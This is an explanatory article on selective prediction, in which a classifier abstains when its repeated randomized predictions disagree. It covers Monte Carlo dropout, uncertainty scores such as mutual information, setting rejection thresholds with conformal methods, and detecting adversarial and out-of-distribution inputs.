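# Rejecting inputs when a model's repeated random predictions disagree

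## What does it mean for a model to abstain when its own predictions disagree?

Rejection by disagreement is a method for deciding when a machine-learning model should abstain. To abstain, or reject, means to return no prediction and pass the input to a fallback such as a person. The model must be partly random, so that two runs on the same input can give different outputs. The system runs the model several times and abstains if too small a fraction of the runs give the most common answer. This fraction is called the agreement, or vote share. The wider field has several names, including selective prediction, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes as a setting where models abstain if confidence is low.

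A small invented case shows the idea. A network sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal, and an operator runs it ten times on each of three pictures:

| Input | Labels from ten runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a cat | cat 10 | 1.0 |
| The same photo after an attacker's small pixel changes | dog 6, cat 3, fox 1 | 0.6 |
| Photo of a bicycle | horse 4, deer 3, dog 2, bird 1 | 0.4 |

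If the system answers only when at least nine runs in ten agree, it labels the cat and sends the other two pictures to a person. A single run would have produced an animal name for all three. Real systems separate pictures less cleanly, because some attacked pictures get the same wrong label in all ten runs and some ordinary ones get different labels across runs.

### Classifiers and the inputs they get wrong

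A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network first computes a raw score, or logit, for every label. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest number, here 0.84, is the softmax confidence.

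Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn against reading 0.84 as the chance that the label is right. In their sketch of a two-class problem, the network's score keeps growing outside the range of the training data, so a point far from any training example receives class 1 with probability 1. The fixed list of labels makes this worse, because the ten numbers for the bicycle must sum to 1 over ten animals.

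A clean input is an ordinary one from the distribution the model was meant for. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that the term has no precise definition. It usually means an image that is close to a real image, by some numerical measure of distance, and that the network mislabels with a high score. The fast gradient sign method, a simple way to make one, computes how the network's error would respond to each pixel and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, like the bicycle, is of a kind the training data did not contain, whether or not anyone has altered it.

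### Accepting, rejecting and keeping count

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair (*f*, *g*), where *f* is the classifier and *g* is 1 if the system should return *f*'s label and 0 if it should return "don't know". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the two parts the predictor and the rejector, and distinguishes rejectors that filter inputs before the predictor processes them from rejectors that use the predictor's output. An agreement check uses the predictor's output, so it needs all ten runs even for inputs it rejects. However, it can catch ambiguous inputs, which a filter that only compares the input with the training data usually cannot.

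Suppose the animal classifier, with no reject rule, mislabels 60 of 1,000 clean photographs. With the rule, it rejects 100 of them and mislabels 18 of the 900 it answers. Its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 90%. Its selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs, falls from 6% to 18/900, or 2%. Its false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs it rejects, is 10%. The rule removes 42 errors but also rejects 58 correct answers, which a person must now supply. If the system also rejects 150 of 200 attacked photographs, its detection rate is 75%. A larger share of attacked photographs would lower coverage but leave the false rejection rate unchanged, because that rate counts only clean inputs.

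Geifman and El-Yaniv measured how much a network's error rate falls when it can reject images. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It got 6.5% of images wrong when it had to answer all of them. When it rejected the images with low softmax confidence, it answered 79% of a test set and got 0.9% of those wrong.

All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold. The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a random bad input as more suspicious than a random good one. For example, if the score is one minus the agreement, two clean pictures might score 0.0 and 0.2, and two attacked ones 0.1 and 0.4. The attacked picture has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything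 under 0.5 means that the score tends to rank good inputs as more suspicious than bad ones. Some experiments count attacked inputs as the bad ones, while others count clean inputs that the model mislabels, and a score that does well on one of these tasks can do badly on the other.

### What varies from run to run

A stochastic forward pass is one run of the model with its random element switched on. The most common random element is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network fits the training data less closely. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran the network many times, a procedure they named Monte Carlo dropout. The trained weights stay the same in every run, and only the mask, the list of switched-off units, changes. How much of the computation can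 vary between runs depends on where in the network dropout is applied. In their digit classifier, dropout acted only before the last fully connected layer, so all runs shared the earlier processing. The method needs no retraining if the network already used dropout, and the runs can be done in parallel.

A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. This distribution, called the posterior, is wide where the training data leave the weight undetermined. Each run draws a new set of weights from the posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of realistic size, so practitioners fit a simpler approximation, often a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Gal and Ghahramani argued theoretically that dropout amounts to one such approximation.

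Another approach alters the input instead of the network. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, apply six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness change, added noise, contrast change, blur and JPEG compression. They define label stability as the fraction of the six that leave the model's original label unchanged. Most such changes need no random draw, but the logic is the same.

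A language model has built-in randomness because it draws each successive piece of an answer from a probability distribution. The same question can therefore produce different responses. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a technique called self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer, assuming that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer while errors lead to a variety of wrong ones.

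These procedures measure different things. Masks and weight draws test how tightly the training data constrained the network's parameters, while changes to the input test how close the picture is to getting a different label. Samples from a language model show the spread of its output distribution, which can be wide just because a question has several good answers.

### Physical noise as a source of samples

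On a digital chip random numbers are expensive. Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Memory Perspective for Probabilistic Trustworthy AI*, model a memory system that must deliver both stored data and random draws. If a fraction α of all accesses calls for a random draw, the combined speed β satisfies

1/β = α/β_rand + (1 − α)/β_data,

where β_rand and β_data are the speeds for random and stored numbers. They put the gap between the two at more than a hundredfold. With a gap of exactly 100, a workload in which 1% of accesses are random already receives its data at about half speed. A Bayesian network that draws every weight at every use receives them at a hundredth.

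Analog chips produce randomness even when it isn't wanted. They multiply and add by physical means, such as accumulating electric charge or letting light waves interfere. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, explains that they use far less energy per operation but are noisy and drift with temperature. Engineers usually train networks to tolerate the noise. At very low energies, however, light and current arrive as countable photons and electrons. According to *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), the resulting shot noise dominates, so a neuron's output is often random even when its input is fixed. Other physical sources of randomness include thermal noise in ordinary transistors and the irregular switching of resistive, phase-change and magnetic memory cells.

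*Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras and colleagues, 2024) describes a processor that uses such noise, drawn from the irregular flicker of light from an erbium-doped optical fibre. The noise level is adjustable, because every run agrees if there is too little noise and predictions on clean inputs scatter if there is too much. Spreading a value over nine light pulses instead of one averages out part of the flicker and cuts the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.29 without changing the mean. Four wavelengths carry independent noise and together yield 70.4 billion samples a second.

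The team trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits from 0 to 8 and held out the nines as out-of-distribution inputs. With the optical noise in place, it classified 99.37% of the known digits correctly. For a known digit, the sampled scores for the correct class were clearly separated from the others, while for a nine, the scores of several classes overlapped. Mutual information, a measure of how much the runs differ, was on average about 25 times higher for nines than for known digits. However, handwritten digits are an easy test, and the optical array that did the arithmetic was only four by four.

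Borras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Co-Design for Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks*, simulated what happens in larger networks when the hardware cannot produce the noise that training calls for. Using an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, they tested how far each hardware limit could be tightened before OOD detection performance fell by 5%. Reducing input precision to as low as 4 bits did little harm. With additive noise on the weights, the hardware needed to represent mean values only up to about 0.05, but with additive noise on the signals between layers, it needed a range beyond 2,000. Retraining can make up for some imperfections, but different hardware is needed if the chip cannot represent the distributions the network requires.

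### Why disagreement is a warning, and what it misses

Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons to reject an input. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, for instance because two classes overlap. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training examples. Repeated random predictions should disagree in both cases. Near a decision boundary, the dividing line between two labels, a slight change to the network or the input is enough to change the predicted label. Far from the training data, functions that fit the training examples equally well can give different answers, and each random draw may select a different function.

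Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1 through twelve positions and ran their dropout network 100 times on each. The network predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. At the start, class 1 scored well above all other classes in every run. In the middle of the sequence, the score ranges of the classes overlapped, and the softmax output for a single class varied between runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. They would send such an image to a human annotator.

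Whether a model's repeated predictions disagree on an adversarial example depends on where the example lies. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that an attack pushes an image off the set of images that could arise naturally. The altered image may end up far from the examples of the wrong class, or near both those examples and the decision boundary. In either case, disagreement can help reveal the attack. Detection is much harder if the image ends up close to the wrong class and well away from the boundary. Difficult clean images also lie near boundaries. Treating them like attacks does little harm if the system only has to decide whether to ask a person, but it causes false alarms if the system must warn of attackers.

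The method's main weakness is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. All the runs share one set of trained parameters, or one distribution over them, so an error built into these recurs in every run. Smith and Gal showed such errors in a dropout network trained on handwritten digits. They used a second network to lay the digits out on a two-dimensional map, decoded points from across the map into images, and measured how much the dropout runs disagreed on each image. The results were sensible close to the training data. Further out, there were "holes", regions where the images were nonsense but the runs still agreed with high confidence, as when they classified one shapeless figure as a 2. Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout exploring only the area around one of the many solutions that fit the data. An attacker can search for these holes. Combining several dropout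 networks trained from different random starts closed some of them.

Stable errors also occur without an attacker. Kalita and Singh found that models for classifying retinal scans kept many of their wrong labels under all the mild changes. For language models, *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample so that repeated sampling can expose them, from errors that the model reproduces reliably, which repeated sampling misses. The second kind is not rare. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites Ding's finding that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the answer was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of the samples from OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1 agreed. Disagreement is therefore decent evidence of trouble, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

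### From the reject option to dropout

The option of giving no answer is older than deep learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked on machines that read printed characters, where worn print and noisy devices made some characters unreadable. He treated recognition as a statistical decision problem, and one of his two criteria was to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. People still compare rejection rules this way, by fixing the coverage and comparing the risk. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

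Researchers were late to apply the reject option to deep networks. Gal and Ghahramani proposed passing uncertain inputs to a human but did not study a rejection threshold. One of their examples, a post office that sorts letters by zip code, is close to Chow's original problem. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote that nobody had considered the reject option for deep networks, and they added a threshold on the variance of the predictions across dropout runs.

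Researchers turned to adversarial inputs in March of the same year. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, reported that a dropout network's uncertainty can be used to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones, and Feinman and colleagues built a detector that used 50 dropout runs. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae followed within months. Each group summarized the runs with a different measure: Li and Gal used the average entropy of the single runs, Rawat's group used mutual information, and Feinman's used variance. Smith and Gal observed a year later that research had mostly overlooked how much that choice matters.

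## How is disagreement turned into a score?

Repeated runs produce a pile of labels and probabilities, and the system needs a single number that it can compare with a threshold. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model T times on the input with its random element switched on.
2. Record each run's label and its probabilities for all the classes.
3. Compute a score from these records.
4. Return a label if the score is on the right side of the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

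The choice of score in step 3 matters because common scores can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

### Five scores

Let p_tc be the probability that run t gives to class c, and let p̄_c be the average of that probability over the T runs. If n_c runs put class c first, the vote share is

V = (largest n_c) / T.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, instead use 1 − V, which they call the variation ratio. It is 0 when all the runs agree and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/C, when the votes split evenly among all C classes.

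A label that barely wins a run counts for as much in the vote share as one that wins easily. The summed variance uses the probabilities themselves:

S = Σ_c (1/T) Σ_t (p_tc − p̄_c)².

A disagreement score has to track each class's probability separately. Kalita and Singh define a measure called confidence deviation, which is the average change in the largest probability, whichever class has it. They point out that this measure can stay near zero when a prediction switches from one class to another at the same confidence.

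The other three scores come from information theory. The entropy of a list of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and ln C if the classes share it equally, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Predictive entropy is H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Expected entropy is the average of the single-run entropies, E = (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t). Mutual information measures how far the single runs lie from their average:

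I = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_tc ln(p_tc / p̄_c).

A run that matches the average adds nothing to this sum, and any other run adds a positive amount. To see how the three quantities fit together, split the logarithm into ln p_tc − ln p̄_c. The terms with ln p_tc add up to −E. In the remaining terms, averaging p_tc over the runs gives p̄_c, so they add up to H(p̄). Therefore I = H(p̄) − E, or

H(p̄) = E + I.

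Predictive entropy is thus the uncertainty inside the single runs plus the uncertainty that comes from the runs differing.

### Three cases

Suppose a classifier has three labels: cat, dog and fox. In case A, every run gives them the probabilities (0.55, 0.40, 0.05). In case B, half the runs give (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) and half give (0.005, 0.99, 0.005). In case C, the picture shows a dog, but every run gives (0.99, 0.005, 0.005).

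| Score | A: steady doubt | B: confident split | C: steady error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Summed variance | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Expected entropy (nats) | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |

In case B, the averaged probabilities are (0.4975, 0.4975, 0.005), which have an entropy of 0.72. Each run's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.06, so almost all of the total entropy comes from disagreement between runs. In case A, none of the total entropy comes from disagreement.

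Predictive entropy therefore ranks A as more suspicious than B, while the vote share, the variance and the mutual information all rank B as more suspicious. A system that rejects entropies above 0.8 sends A to a person and answers B. A system that requires a vote share of 0.9 answers A and sends B to a person. Neither system seems sensible if the aim is to avoid errors. The second answers A even though A's probabilities, taken at face value, imply that "cat" is wrong 45% of the time.

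Real runs are never as uniform as in A, and a little variation helps. The gap between cat and dog is 0.15. If the gap in each run followed a bell curve centered on 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.15, about one run in six would predict "dog", and the vote share would drop to about 0.84.

An easy photograph of a cat can produce the same outputs as case C. Every score is calculated from those outputs alone, so no formula can reject one image and accept the other.

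### The argument for mutual information

Rawat and colleagues compared the variation ratio, predictive entropy and mutual information in 2017, and the choice of score seemed to make little difference. They trained four kinds of Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits, and all three scores rose markedly when they altered the images to fool the networks.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace an older use of mutual information to Lindley's 1956 work on experimental design and to active learning, in which a system chooses which examples a person should label next. An example is worth labelling if its label would provide a lot of information about the model's parameters.

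Smith and Gal applied this reasoning to adversarial detection in 2018. They distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. A model trained on fair coin flips should predict fifty-fifty however many flips it has processed, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. They measured aleatoric uncertainty by expected entropy and epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is how much an input's label would be expected to reveal about the model's parameters. If mutual information is low, the training data have already settled what the model should predict for that input, even if the prediction is fifty-fifty.

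Like Feinman's group, they assumed that adversarial images lie away from the set of natural images, so both predictive entropy and mutual information should rise on them. But predictive entropy also rises on ambiguous natural images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, so a detector based on it would raise false alarms. In the table, an ambiguous digit is case A and an adversarial image is ideally case B.

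To test this, they blended pairs of digits in two ways. Mixing the pixels gives two overlaid digits, which resemble nothing in the training set. Mixing the compressed codes that a second network assigns to the digits gives a plausible shape halfway between them. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information peaked for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant across the plausible ones. The same difference appeared in the halfway blends of 3,000 random pairs.

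Smith and Gal also noted a limit to this argument. Attacks usually lower the probability of the current class or raise that of a target class, which has the side effect of producing low entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy cannot be negative. An attack that pushes predictive entropy close to zero therefore also lowers mutual information, resulting in case C. In their detection tests on photographs of cats and dogs, only mutual information was useful, though other researchers have since re-examined those results.

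Smith and Gal also explained why the simpler variance score had worked for Feinman's group. If one expands the logarithms in the mutual information as a series, the first term is the summed variance. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a different expansion, around the averaged probabilities, which gives

I ≈ ½ Σ_c (variance of class c) / p̄_c.

Both approximations give about 0.49 in case B, where the true value is 0.66. They differ more for unlikely classes. A class with an average probability of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the summed variance but 0.005 to the newer formula's result.

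Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, had already used the same ratio of variance to mean. They reasoned that runs which agree on the winning class should also give similar probabilities to the other classes. Their agreement score is the reciprocal of the summed ratios plus the reciprocal of the predictive entropy. It is about 2.4 in case B. In cases A and C the runs do not vary at all, so the first reciprocal is enormous and the entropy hardly affects the score. The score therefore still accepts case A.

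### False certainty far from the data

Mutual information measures only the variation that the random draws produce, and they produce too little in the "holes" that Smith and Gal found in their dropout network. Their maps also showed large areas far from any training digit where predictive entropy was high but mutual information was low. Entropy gave the better warning there, although in theory mutual information is the better score for unfamiliar inputs.

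Li and Gal explain that dropout tends to stay near one solution because the fitting procedure penalizes an approximation for including weights that the posterior rules out, but not for omitting weights that the posterior allows.

*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports a similar failure in regression, where the output is a number. The training data was two-dimensional, with a hole in the region it covered. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty usually grows with distance from the data, had low variance near the training points and higher variance in the hole. The dropout network made large errors in the hole, but its runs varied by about the same amount everywhere, so a better formula for turning disagreement into a score would not have helped.

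### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split into expected entropy (E) and mutual information (I) as standard for active learning, selective prediction and OOD detection, and credits Smith and Gal with popularizing it. Critics accept the equation H(p̄) = E + I but deny that its two parts measure what their names suggest.

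Bickford Smith and colleagues list Smith and Gal's paper among those that don't clearly distinguish a model's predictions from the process that generates the data. Expected entropy describes the model's present beliefs, so it is at best an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data. Mutual information is therefore only an estimate of the uncertainty that more data could remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this estimate on models simple enough for exact calculation and found that it could be far off when there were few training examples. Even so, mutual information was better than predictive entropy at choosing which examples to label. They suggest that it is a better estimate of what the model would learn from the next label than of what it would learn in the long run.

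Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose a model for a yes-or-no question has narrowed the possibilities to two: the answer is certainly yes, or it is certainly no. This is an extreme form of case B. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, it is at its maximum, and mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But it is close to zero if it means the number of explanations still possible, because only two remain. On this second view, uncertainty should be greatest when every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, yet mutual information is then only 0.19 nats.

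Another dispute is over whether epistemic uncertainty is always reducible. Many textbooks define it as the part of uncertainty that disappears with more data, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some of the mutual information can remain however much data of the same sort is added. For example, two versions of the animal classifier might agree on all animals and differ only on bicycles. More animal photographs can't show which version is right, but one labelled photograph of a bicycle might.

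The two quantities are also correlated in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi's group in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means identical rankings. The scores meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty detected OOD inputs about as well as the epistemic ones.

In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found a partly mathematical reason why mutual information and expected entropy are linked for confident models. With T runs and C classes, mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the smaller of T and C. Low values are also restricted. If ten runs are each completely certain and all choose the same class, mutual information is 0. If one of them chooses another class, it is 0.33 nats. Values in between are possible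 only if at least one run is unsure, which also raises expected entropy.

The same group trained image networks with 4 to 41 million parameters and held out three classes as out-of-distribution inputs. As the networks grew, mutual information shrank to about 20% of the total uncertainty, and expected entropy often detected the held-out classes better than mutual information did. Larger ensembles improved detection with both scores and raised mutual information's share of the total uncertainty.

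Some researchers have changed the formula in response. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance for each class instead:

p̄_c(1 − p̄_c) = average of p_tc(1 − p_tc) + variance of p_tc.

For the class "cat" in case B, this gives 0.250 = 0.007 + 0.243, so nearly all of the variance again comes from disagreement. The paper prefers this split because mutual information lacks several desirable properties of an uncertainty measure, such as being highest under complete ignorance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated, but still uses mutual information because it is widespread, has a strong conceptual basis and works in practice.

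A rule for abstaining may not need the separation at all. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the expected loss is one minus the largest averaged probability, which is 0.45 for case A, 0.50 for case B and 0.01 for case C. The rule should then treat A and B nearly the same, since a wrong label does the same harm whatever caused it. This reasoning relies on the averaged probabilities being roughly right, which is doubtful for attacked or unfamiliar inputs. A system that must warn of attackers also has a reason to distinguish A from B.

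### How many runs are enough?

All the scores are estimates, because another T runs would give slightly different values. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, state the basic rule: the variance of an average over T independent runs is the variance of a single run divided by T. A vote for "cat" is 1 or 0. If its long-run frequency is v, the measured vote share has a standard deviation of

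√(v(1 − v)/T).

For v = 0.9, the error is 0.095 with ten runs and 0.03 with a hundred, so ten times the computation reduces it by a factor of only about three.

An error of 0.095 can change the decision. Suppose the model answers only when at least nine of ten runs agree. An input with a true vote share of 0.9 fails this test 26% of the time, so the same photograph may receive a label on one occasion and go to a person on another. An input with a true share of 0.7 passes 15% of the time. With a hundred runs and a requirement of ninety votes, the input at 0.7 almost never passes, but the input at 0.9 still passes only about 58% of the time because its true share equals the threshold. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since an input with a true share of 0.74 gives ten identical labels about one time in twenty.

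Small samples also bias some scores in a predictable direction. In case B the true vote share is 0.5, but the larger vote count in ten runs averages 6.2, so the input looks more settled than it is. Estimates of mutual information are too low on average. With only two runs, both give the same label half the time and the estimate is 0. Otherwise it is 0.66, the true value, so the average is 0.33. With ten runs the average is about 0.61. A threshold tuned with a hundred runs is therefore slightly wrong for ten.

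Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the score with each run left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. It needs no extra model runs, but they warn that it may not remove the bias when T is small. With two runs in case B, the corrected estimate is either 0 or 1.32. These estimates are right on average but useless for a single picture, and 1.32 is above the maximum possible mutual information for three classes.

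The cost of the runs grows in proportion to T, and Pim and Pryer note that dozens per input are common. Experiments suggest that fewer will often do. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested dropout on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image:

| Runs | AUROC of the uncertainty score | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.832 | 0.93 |
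| 30 | 0.838 | 1.42 |

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) found that the benefit of extra runs levelled off after ten. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 runs for two-class problems and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

These results are consistent with the arithmetic above because an AUROC summarizes the ranking of many inputs, most of which are probably far from any threshold, and random errors in individual scores barely change it. For an operator who needs the same input to receive the same decision every time, the error in a single score matters, and ten runs may be too few to make that error small enough.

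If dropout acts only near the output, the system can save computation by running the earlier layers once and repeating only the last part. Smith and Gal did this with their cat and dog classifier, using 20 runs. However, the runs then share the same early features and can disagree only about how to use them. When the system changes the input instead, the whole network must process each altered image. Kalita and Singh's check with six altered versions of each image took 8 to 15 times the computation of a single run.

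### Averaging the runs is a different use of them

The system can also use the same T runs to choose its answer, by averaging their probabilities and returning the class with the largest p̄_c. Averaging is meant to cancel out errors peculiar to single runs. The system uses disagreement to decide whether to answer at all. Researchers have compared agreement with averaged confidence as predictors of error, and the formulas don't guarantee that either will predict better.

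Averaging discards the spread between runs. A system that received only the averages in cases A and B could not detect that the runs agreed in one and split in the other. The average and the vote can also favour different labels. If two runs give cat 0.51 and dog 0.49, and a third gives cat 0.05 and dog 0.95, "cat" wins the vote two to one, but "dog" has the higher average, 0.64.

Random runs can give a useful measure of disagreement even when averaging them doesn't improve the prediction. Smith and Gal's cat and dog classifier was less accurate when they averaged its dropout runs than when they switched dropout off and ran it once, although its uncertainty estimates were sensible. They suspected that their dropout rate was too high. With such a model, an operator could take the label from the run without dropout and use the random runs only to decide whether to reject the input.

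Bakhshi Germi, Rahtu and Huttunen (2021), in *Selective Probabilistic Classifier Based on Hypothesis Testing*, combine the two uses. Their system runs the network T times, finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each class's score, and picks the class with the highest mean. It then compares that class with each of the others by computing

Z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/T + σ₂²/T),

and it answers only if every Z is above a threshold. This asks whether the leading class would still have the highest average if one repeated the experiment, which is not the same as asking whether the runs agree. Suppose that two classes have means of 0.5 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 0.3. Z is 0.75 with ten runs and 2.4 with a hundred. With a threshold of 2, the system rejects the input in the first case and accepts it in the second, although the individual runs are just as scattered as before.

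## Where should the rejection threshold be set, and what does it cost?

An operator can set a threshold without knowing what attacks to expect, because the false rejection rate depends only on clean inputs. The operator chooses an acceptable rate, say 5%, and computes the disagreement score on clean inputs that were not used in training and need no labels. The threshold is the score that 5% of these inputs exceed. This procedure can't estimate the detection rate, which depends on the attack.

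### A guarantee from clean inputs

The top 5% of a finite sample only approximates the top 5% of future inputs. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a standard correction. They sort the n held-out scores from lowest to highest and take the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the chosen rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The system rejects a new input if its score is higher than this one. Their detector looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, not for disagreement between runs, but the rule works with any score.

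With 1,000 clean inputs and α = 5%, k is 951. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The system rejects it only if its score lands in the top 50 places, so the probability of rejection is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. With fewer than 19 clean inputs, k is larger than n, and the only threshold with a 5% guarantee is one that rejects nothing. Statisticians call this method split conformal prediction, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents it as a way to limit false alarms in outlier detection.

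The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. As *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) explains, the rate for any one set can be higher. In theory, the standard deviation of the rate across sets is about 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration inputs and 0.7 with 1,000. Yun and colleagues measured 2.0 and 0.6 by drawing many calibration sets from the same images. With 100 inputs, one set in twenty led to a false rejection rate above 8.3%. With 5,000 inputs, the rate on 5,000 other images was 5.58%.

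A single threshold can also reject some classes more often than others, such as 1% of cats and 15% of foxes, while still averaging 5%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class, at the 95th percentile of the clean scores in that class. If a class has fewer than 20 calibration images, they use the overall threshold instead. Their score comes from a second network rather than from repeated runs, and equals one minus the probability that this network gives to the first network's label. On three image collections, the system rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean images.

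### With ten runs there are few thresholds to choose from

A vote share from ten runs can take at most ten values, so many inputs have the same score. Suppose the clean photographs divide as follows:

| Votes for the most common label | Share of clean inputs | False rejection rate if the system requires at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 16% |
| 9 | 7% | 9% |
| 8 | 4% | 5% |
| 7 | 2% | 3% |
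| 6 or fewer | 3% | – |

An operator willing to reject up to 8% of clean inputs can reject only 5%, because the next available threshold would reject 9%. The conformal rule gives the lower rate automatically, because its threshold falls on a group of inputs with tied scores and it rejects only inputs that score strictly worse than that group.

The system could reach 8% by also rejecting a random three-quarters of the inputs with exactly eight votes. Franc and Prusa (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a randomized rule of this general kind is optimal. In practice it seems better to break the ties with a second score, such as the winning label's average probability, since the label may win its eight votes more narrowly on one picture than on another. More runs also make the steps finer.

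### An attacker who tries again

Suppose the system answers only if at least eight of ten runs agree. If each run has a 90% chance of giving an ordinary photograph its most common label, the system accepts the photograph 93% of the time. If each run has a 60% chance of labeling an attacked photograph "dog", the system accepts it about 17% of the time.

If the system draws new random masks for every submission, the attacker can send the same picture again. With a 17% chance of success on each try, the attacker has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.83⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries, and needs about six tries on average.

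An attacker can resubmit an input to a random classifier until it makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If the classifier is right about the input with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. A classifier with fixed randomness gives the same answer each time, so resubmitting doesn't help the attacker. The researchers compared random and fixed versions of randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The random version was less robust to repeated tries, even with the 100 copies per prediction that the method's inventors used.

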